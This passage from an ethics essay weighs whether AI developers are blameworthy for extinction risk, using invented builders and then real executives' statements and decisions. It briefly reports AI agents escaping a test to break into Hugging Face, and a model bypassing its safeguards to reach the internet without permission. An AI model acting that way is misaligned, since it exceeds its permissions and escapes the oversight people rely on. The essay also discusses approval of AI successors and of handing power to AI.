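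If Dev's inquiry was good enough, his reply clears him of blame for the decision he based on it. It does not automatically clear him for his later decisions, because he has to reconsider when new warnings arrive. Simons adds that people can owe something even when they are not at fault. If you run over somebody's dog through no fault of your own, you should still apologize. If Dev learned from a narrow escape that his critics had been right, he would owe people much more than an apology, and he would first have to stop the work.

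### "Someone else would build it"

So far each builder has been the only person who could make the choice. Now suppose a rival is ready to build an identical system if Ben stops. Ben could truthfully say that stopping would not make anybody safer. Ana could truthfully say the same, and she is trying to kill everyone, so the reply can't clear a person of blame just by being true.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong even if it makes nobody worse off, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Ben's case differs slightly because the rival hasn't acted yet. Ben is more like a hired killer who knows that his client has a second killer waiting. Few people would blame the killer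 less because of the second one, since he is just as willing to kill for money either way.

Some builders might say that their contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover answered this kind of argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have doubts about harming anyone, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. If tiny shares excused people, none of the thousands of engineers on a project would ever be to blame for the harm it caused.

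Accused builders have a better reply if they took part to slow the work down. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, a chemist who badly needs a job and could get one at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thinks it is too simple to say that George should obviously accept, because this ignores how much his own commitments matter. Still, few of us would blame George much if he took the job to slow the research down.

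Cho could make the same defense, that a less careful builder would take over if she left. Ben can't use this defense because he is the kind of builder Cho would worry about.

Even if the reply excused Ben for building the system, it would not excuse him for refusing the precaution. If a rival would replace him, he can still bring the risk down to 4%, which the rival might not do. The precaution is also cheap if several rivals are building at the same time. If nine other systems each had a separate 5% chance of killing everyone, Ben's $1 billion would prevent about 52 million expected deaths, because in some cases another system would have killed everyone anyway. The cost would be about $19 per death prevented, instead of $12.

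The reply would be stronger if the precaution slowed Ben and allowed a rival to launch a system with a 20% risk. Refusing to pay might then be the safer choice, and a builder who had worked this out would not be indifferent. But he should also want a rule that slows his rivals as much as him. If he opposes any such rule, it is hard to believe that he is refusing because of the risk from his rivals. When builders all cite one another as a reason to carry on, they also help to make the reply true.

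### "Nothing can be done"

None of the builders who know the 5% figure could honestly reply that they had no power to order a precaution, because each of them has the authority to order one that works. A junior engineer whose managers ignore her warnings could honestly give this reply. We can't blame her for failing to order a precaution, though we might blame her for staying in the job.

A builder who thinks replacement is inevitable rejects Ben's 5% estimate. If he thinks his own system will bring it about, he is more culpable than Ben under the *Model Penal Code*'s ranking, because he acts knowingly, not just recklessly. He can avoid this by saying that replacement would happen without him, but that defense relies on what other people would do, and the hired killer could use it too.

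Ancient philosophers discussed a similar excuse, which Cicero describes in *On Fate*. A sick man is told that fate has already settled whether he will recover, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that he may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Likewise, a builder who thinks the future is already settled doesn't know that precautions play no part in bringing it about.

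Even if replacement were inevitable, its timing would matter, just as we don't excuse murder on the grounds that everyone dies eventually. If Ben could delay replacement by ten years, most people alive would get up to ten more years of life.

Sometimes "nothing can be done" only means that the system can't be built safely. The builder can still decide not to build it. He is like Simons's one-chance arsonist, who is less culpable than the impatient one but still culpable.

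Fatalism can be a sign of despair or of indifference. Someone who spent years arguing for precautions, and gave up when nobody listened, may care a great deal about the people at risk. But a builder might say that nothing can be done about extinction while he hires lawyers, insures his offices and lobbies against taxes. He evidently thinks that effort makes a difference when his own interests are at stake. His belief that effort can't protect other people saves him money and trouble, and if he never tested it, the most likely explanation is that he didn't care enough to.

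### "Our successors would be as valuable as we are"

A builder might accept that his system could replace humanity but deny that this would be bad. Ben can't honestly give this reply, since he would prefer that nobody died. Fay might believe that replacement wouldn't be bad, but that belief had no effect on her refusal to pay. The reply matters most for Ana, if she works towards replacement because she sincerely thinks it would be right.

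A court would not accept this kind of defence, because criminal law does not let people choose their own values. Philosophers disagree about whether we should blame people who do wrong because they are mistaken about what is right.

Rosen thinks moral ignorance excuses people in the same way as ignorance of facts, unless they earlier failed to take some precaution, such as thinking harder. In Harman's account of Rosen's argument, a person may not have known that he should take the precaution, and then we have to ask whether he was to blame for not knowing that. The questions stop only when we find something he did while knowing he should not, so on this view all blame starts with a person acting against his own judgement.

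Rosen applies this to a slaveholder in the ancient world whose slaves are captives from wars. Everyone agrees that being a slave is a terrible misfortune, but nobody has ever suggested to him that keeping slaves is wrong, and he thinks about morality as much as other people do. Rosen concludes that he is not to blame, which does not mean that slavery was permissible. Rosen likewise says in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) that a kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar acts wrongly, whether or not she is to blame. *Ethics Is Hard* (2019) lists other philosophers who say or suggest that moral ignorance excuses, including Susan Wolf, Sarah Buss and Michael Zimmerman.

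This view has some appeal, because it seems unfair to blame a person for not doing something that, as far as he could tell, he had no reason to do. But it would excuse many people. Ben may never have asked himself whether it was wrong to keep the money. If he didn't, he didn't act against his own judgement, and before blaming him Rosen would have to find something else that Ben did while knowing it was wrong.

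Harman has a good answer in Ben's case. Alice's example shows that a false belief can excuse, but Ben doesn't falsely believe that ignoring the danger is permissible. He just hasn't thought about it. The same answer applies to a builder who is unsure whether AI successors would make replacement acceptable. If he thinks there is an even chance that he is doing something terribly wrong, he is in no better position than Alice was with the sugar.

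This answer doesn't apply to Ana, who is sure that she is right. William FitzPatrick argued that most people who are sure of a bad moral view have not thought about it properly. His example, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), is Mr Potter, a businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter decides to close a business, costing many people their jobs, and thinks that this is aggressive but permissible. FitzPatrick says Potter may be to blame because arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity kept him from taking other views seriously.

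Harman thinks this makes ethics look too easy. She describes a businessman who is bothered when his brother calls his methods ruthless. He discusses the criticism at length with his brother, talks to other people, and decides that economic progress always has casualties. He has thought about the question as carefully as anyone could expect and still reached the wrong answer.

Harman still blames a slaveholder who believes slavery is permissible. One of her explanations builds on Arpaly's view that people are to blame when they act from too little concern for what in fact matters morally. Wanting to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is not enough. Harman extends this to beliefs. Thinking an act is wrong because it hurts people is one way of caring about whether people get hurt, so someone who fails to see that it is wrong may care too little. The slaveholder knows that he is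 enslaving a human being, and Harman thinks this knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy despite his moral belief.

The builder might object that he had good reasons for his moral beliefs. Harman suspects that people who know what they are doing usually have enough evidence that it is wrong, though she doesn't defend this claim. If some of them don't, she accepts that they are still blameworthy, and that it is bad luck to have grown up in circumstances that made them worse people. Simons is more lenient about this kind of luck. He says that if a 16-year-old has a vicious character because his parents are white supremacists, the difficulty of changing might count in his favour.

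Suppose Ana has read her critics and answered them in good faith. Rosen would have to say that she is not to blame for trying to kill everyone, which is very hard to accept. She also has a weaker excuse than Rosen's slaveholder, whom nobody had ever argued with, because she knows that most people would object to dying for the sake of an AI system.

Ana's belief that successors would be as valuable as we are doesn't support what she is doing. Another person's life is as valuable as yours, but I may not kill you to make room for him. Ana would also need to believe that it is permissible to kill people without their consent if something equally valuable replaces them. Even if false moral beliefs can excuse people, her belief about successors would not make her act permissible if it were true.

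Ana's conviction still bears on how much she is to blame. She might gladly accept a future in which people and AI systems both did well, if someone showed her how to bring it about. She would then be giving people's lives some weight, and would have something in common with Antill's desperate man, who killed only because he could find no other way. If she would turn that future down, her concern for successors looks more like a wish to be rid of people. She is not indifferent in either case, because what happens to humanity affects what she does. But someone who acts with great conviction on a mistaken view of what matters can deserve more blame than someone who never thought about it.

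### "Every large undertaking kills someone"

Simons's lifelong driver can be nearly certain of having an accident without being guilty of knowingly destroying other people's property. Simons makes a similar point about Wal-Mart, which is so large that it can be sure thousands of its workers are undocumented, however carefully it checks them. This should not make it guilty of knowingly hiring them, because then a company could become a criminal just by growing.

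Ben might say the same is true of technology. Bridges, railways and vaccines have all killed people, and their builders knew they would.

The driver's accident is what Simons calls "faultless", meaning that it happens even though he drives properly. The excuse covers only the harm that remains after someone has taken reasonable care. We may not blame a company for building a bridge even if it knows that two of its 10,000 workers are likely to die. But we would blame it if a worker fell because it had refused to pay for a guard rail. In one of Simons's examples, a bomber pilot can save a village by bombing either of two places. He chooses the one that will get him back to base sooner, although a few more civilians will die there. The fact that some deaths were unavoidable doesn't excuse the extra ones. Similarly, even if building AI always carried some risk, Ben would still be to blame for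 the percentage point of risk he could have removed.

This reply is more plausible from Cho, because she did pay. But Simons makes an exception for someone who knowingly imposes "a high, concentrated risk of serious harm" on another person, and a 4% chance of death almost certainly counts as high. Each bridge worker had a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying and agreed to do the job for a wage. Cho exposes each person on Earth to a risk 200 times as great without asking them.

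A risk can be concentrated even when it falls on everyone. The driver's risk is spread thinly because he will hit very few people, so any particular stranger is very unlikely to be hit. With the builders' systems, each person faces the same 4% or 5% risk whether the population is one or 8.3 billion, because the disaster would kill everyone.

Pointing out that there will probably be no deaths doesn't help Ben. The driver and the bridge company could expect a small amount of harm and be fairly sure it would stay small. If Ben's risk were spread out in the same way, so that 415 million people were certain to die in separate accidents, nobody would accept those deaths as a normal side effect of a new technology.

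### What would change the verdict on Ben

Ben would be like Dev if he had investigated the 5% estimate carefully and wrongly concluded that it was baseless. He would be more like Cho if he had refused the precaution because it would help a more dangerous rival, or because he had spent the money on something he had good reason to think would make people safer. A sincere belief that AI successors should replace us would not help him, because acting on it would make him like Ana.

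The Ben who knows the figure and gives it no weight can truthfully say that he has rivals, that humanity may not last forever, and that bridges kill people too. At most, the point about rivals might reduce his blame for building the system, but not for refusing to spend 12 cents per person to make it safer. If he had believed all these things and also cared about the danger, he would still have paid.

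Sometimes a builder gives several replies, and they may not fit together. He can't have launched his system both because it was harmless and because the harm was inevitable. If he first says there is no danger and then, when critics produce evidence of it, says a rival would have caused it anyway, he may have changed his mind. But if he keeps changing his reply without changing his plans, probably none of the replies was his reason for going ahead.

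## What AI developers have said and done

We can judge real developers, unlike the six invented builders, only by what they have said and done in public, and their words can mislead us. Executives may play the danger down to reassure customers, or play it up to make their products sound powerful. A builder who is indifferent to the danger also has little reason to talk about it, so it is not surprising that most of the best-known statements express approval, fatalism or worry.

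### Approval

Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the top prize in his field, is probably the most prominent defender of AI successors. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will end up with resources and power. He encouraged people to think positively about this. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he wrote that we should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

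In October 2025 David A. Price published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarizes the essay and reproduces its main quotations. Sutton told Price that people might one day no longer be the most interesting part of the universe. If they were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

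This sounds as though Sutton would welcome replacement, but he told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and replacement happens without people's consent. It is unclear how much that condition matters to him, because an inevitable change will happen whether or not people agree to it. He also told Patel that most people already have little say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments.

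Sutton builds AI as well as commenting on it. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, the podcaster Daniel Faggella introduced him as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a company trying to build human-level AI. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed describe their plan for a very large system that never stops learning.

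Nothing in these interviews shows that Sutton does this work in order to replace anybody. Someone who thinks succession is coming anyway has less reason than Ana to make it his purpose. Sutton also plays down the danger. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he attributes public fear partly to politics, and NUS News quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He therefore resembles Dev in what he believes about the risk and perhaps Fay in what he would accept. Unlike Eli, he has clearly thought about the question. He may also give AI systems more moral weight than most people do. In a debate that Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

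The evidence about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is much thinner. Price drew on *Life 3.0*, in which the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party. Tegmark says Page argued there that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being a "speciesist", meaning someone who thinks less of a form of life because it is made of silicon. Musk has told the story too, but he runs an AI company that competes with Google. Even if Page said exactly this, it was an argument at a party, and nobody has connected it to a decision he made at Google. He may share Fay's attitude, or he may just enjoy provoking his friends.

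Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that some AI researchers think people should "get out of the way". He said they are few but hold influential positions. He did not name them, so we can't check what they have done. Faggella, who also appears in Price's essay, openly argues that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. That is closer to Ana's aim than anything Sutton has said, though Faggella mainly interviews and writes about the people who build AI.

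The claim in Landymore's headline that industry figures are "secretly hoping" for humanity's end goes beyond the quotations. Sutton and Faggella speak openly, and Sutton's remark that an outcome would be acceptable doesn't express a hope that it will happen. None of these people seems indifferent in the everyday sense, because they all have strong opinions about what should come after us. But only their conduct could show whether they give enough weight to the people alive now.

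### Fatalism

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI, also expects machines to take over, but he regrets it. At an event reported by the University of Toronto, he said humanity was probably "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. He added, "That's my best guess and I hope I'm wrong."

Hinton left Google in 2023. The online book *Neuron Makers* says he phoned the company's chief executive to resign because he wanted to speak freely about the danger. It also quotes him telling the *New York Times* that he consoled himself about his life's work with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done it if he hadn't. Calling it an excuse suggests he doubted that it cleared him of blame.

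The procedure does not count later regret as evidence of what someone cared about earlier. Hinton's regret is therefore little evidence of what he cared about during his decades of research, especially as he may not have seen the danger then. But he also gave up a senior job to warn people, and that conduct shows that the danger had begun to affect his decisions.

Musk has predicted for more than a decade that people will one day be like pets to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Musk recently compared our future selves to "pet Labradors". Musk also supports connecting human brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI. He builds AI despite his prediction, but we can't tell from the prediction alone whether he does so because he thinks he can improve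 the outcome or because he has stopped worrying about it.

### Worry

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) mentions "the possibility of existential risk", which means a risk to humanity's survival or future, and calls making superintelligence safe an open research question. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that AI could go very badly if people lose control of the future to it or if a single person or company gains too much power.

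Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given similar warnings. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, co-founder Jack Clark (2025) compared people to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He warned that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly.

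Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Musk has gone as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that people survive. All three estimates are well above the 5% in the builders' story. But they cover AI as a whole, so a developer could accept them without thinking that his own system carries that risk.

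These statements show that the leaders of both companies know about the danger, so they can't say, as Eli could, that it never occurred to them. They might still be like Ben or like Cho, and we can't tell which from their statements, because anyone can express worry without giving anything up.

### The argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post viewed more than 100 million times, accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that executives tone this down for the press and express more fear in private.

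Coxon wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". If he is right, some of OpenAI's staff resemble Eli or Ben, while Anthropic's staff resemble Cho when she replies that somebody worse would take her place.

Jacob Coxon is only one witness, but he had little to gain. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would as the race became more intense. He knew OpenAI for longer, having spent most of his three years in the industry there. But "have not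 deeply internalized" is his impression of other people's minds, and he did not describe a precaution that anybody had refused.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He said that current models could not do this and that Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, a colleague who also works on safety, backed Coxon's posts in a personal capacity.

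Hubinger's job counts against reading his post as a confession of indifference. He names a terrible risk and stays at the company, but he spends his working life looking for the missing precautions. He is closest to Cho, though he can't order a delay himself. It is fair to ask whether he should stay at a company that builds such systems, but that question is about whether the risk is justified, not whether he is indifferent to it, and he gives the danger a good deal of weight. Axios reports that some people took the post for clever marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

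Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee in the same week. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could die. A board member has some power over precautions, so his later votes will be better evidence of his concern than this statement.

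### A weaker promise and two pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more dangerous. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

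The change cost Anthropic nothing and spared it a possible later cost. The implied reason for the close-race exception is that stopping would not make anyone safer if a rival carried on. Cho could sincerely believe this, and Ben could say it to save money. The February decision does not show which of them Anthropic's leaders resemble. It does show that there was a limit to what they would sacrifice for safety, and that they lowered this limit when competition intensified.

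OpenAI interrupted its training twice in the following months, each time after its systems had misbehaved. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it had permission to do.

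In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They don't say how large that cost was, but a company loses ground when it stops work on its best models while its rivals continue, and it gives up sales when it shelves a finished model.

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of concern than any essay, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that cared only about profit would also have had good reasons to stop. An AI system that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, and few customers want a model that ignores its instructions. Ben would have ordered these pauses too if his lawyers had told him to. So OpenAI's leaders acted as Cho would have, but we can't be very confident that they did so for her reasons.

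### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers in a country build systems above a certain level of ability. Altman agreed with Amodei almost at once, and Musk also supported him. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps and immediately committed Anthropic to one of them, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

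A company gives up much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. It risks more by letting evaluators in, since they may find things it would rather keep quiet. It also counts in Amodei's favour that he asked for a rule that would restrain Anthropic along with its rivals.

Critics think he wants the rule for other reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the later version of his proposals, which would require companies to assess risks before each training run and let a regulator ban the release of dangerous models. According to the longer Chinese edition, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to shape the rules in its favor. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slowing down would help the companies' finances, because each new model costs far more than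 the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation. He says companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching this debate and mostly distrusts the industry.

The companies' lobbying is more useful evidence than their critics' suspicions. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and the company's lobbyist promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The public record doesn't show whether he had always thought so or the criticism changed the company's position.

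Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, took a different view three days after Amodei's essay, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. Meta lost some time in the market as a result. He seems to think each company can judge for itself when to wait.

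Rejecting the safety measure that others favour doesn't make Zuckerberg indifferent. He might think, like Dev, that the risk is small, or that separate precautions work well enough. But his argument has a weak point, because a company that waits alone bears the whole loss while its rivals catch up. Someone who cared a lot about the danger would want to know how many delays Meta could sustain on those terms. We can't tell from one remark and one delay whether Zuckerberg has asked that question.

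### Anthropic's six-week delay

The most informative decision was Anthropic's delay of pre-training for its next model until at least January 2027, which Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The decision came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published a second essay. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Amodei stressed that no security incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the delay, and said the company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment first.

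Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* puts the delay at six weeks or more. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, according to UA.News, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January. He acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

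Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors. The wait hinders the company somewhat because it relies heavily on its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude already wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. But Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait is understandable if he fears that rivals would overtake the company during a longer one, but by his own standard it is doing less than the situation requires.

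This is stronger evidence of concern than OpenAI's pauses, because no accident forced Anthropic to act. But Mills reports that many people see Anthropic as being in the lead, and a company that is ahead risks less by waiting. The February policy still allowed for pauses when the company had a significant lead, so we can't tell from the delay what Anthropic would do if it were behind. Anthropic's shares also rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Other news about the shares came out that day, and the delay may have limited the rise a little, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious sacrifice.

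Six weeks looks short given the developers' own estimates of the danger. Suppose the delay cost Anthropic $10 billion and lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. It would prevent 830,000 expected deaths at about $12,000 each. That is an extremely good price, and someone who believed the 10% figure would want a much longer delay at the same rate, unless it would only give a less careful company the lead. Nobody knows the real cost or how much safer the delay will make the model, so this calculation can't prove anyone guilty. But it shows that, as with Cho's payment, one precaution isn't enough to establish how much weight a person gives to the danger.

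Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Keeping this commitment when doing so is expensive would be evidence that OpenAI means it.

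### Handing over control

A dispute in November 2026 raised the possibility that some developers would deliberately give away humanity's power. Mills, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, reported that some employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She also described an old slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that summed up the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

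Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect a handover but don't always think it would be good. His distinction matters here because someone can predict a handover, as Hinton does, without wanting one.

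Amodei denied the charge the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a longer text, in which he calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and says people confuse this with letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His remark in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" fits this explanation reasonably well.

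Even the view that Mills attributes to some employees doesn't support replacement. People could let AI systems make certain decisions, keep the power to change their minds, and go on mattering as much as before. The worry is that they might hand over so much that they couldn't take it back. Recommending a handover without asking what would happen to people afterwards would show disregard, but nobody has reported that any Anthropic employee did so. A slide of uncertain purpose and an anonymous account of internal conversations are poor grounds for accusing anyone of Ana's fault.

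### Which builders they resemble

The table matches each pattern with the invented builder it most resembles. The confidence levels are rough and apply to the public pattern, not the person's private thoughts.

| Pattern | Closest builder | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton's welcome for AI successors | Dev about the danger, perhaps Fay about the outcome | Low |
| Page's reported remarks at a party | Fay, if the story is accurate and he meant it | Very low |
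| Hinton's fatalism and his resignation | Cho since he left Google, but unclear before then | Moderate |
| Hubinger's warning while he works on alignment | Cho, without her authority | Moderate |
| OpenAI staff who, Coxon says, have not taken in the stakes | Eli or Ben | Low |
| Anthropic's weaker promise in February | Cho or Ben | Low |
| OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model | Cho, though Ben might have done the same | Low to moderate |
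| Amodei's call for binding rules and Anthropic's delay | Cho | Moderate |
| Zuckerberg's view that no joint slowdown is needed | Dev or Cho | Low |

Cho appears most often, but that should not be very reassuring, because she still goes ahead at a 4% risk without asking anyone's permission. A developer who resembles her can answer the charge of indifference but still has to justify the remaining danger.

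No prominent developer clearly matches Ben, partly because companies announce the precautions they take but rarely the ones they reject. A manager who gave the danger no weight would leave little evidence except an unfunded proposal. The evidence that could identify such a manager is inside the companies, in the safety measures staff requested, their expected cost, and the reasons managers gave for refusing them. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees might see some of it, if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promise to let them in.
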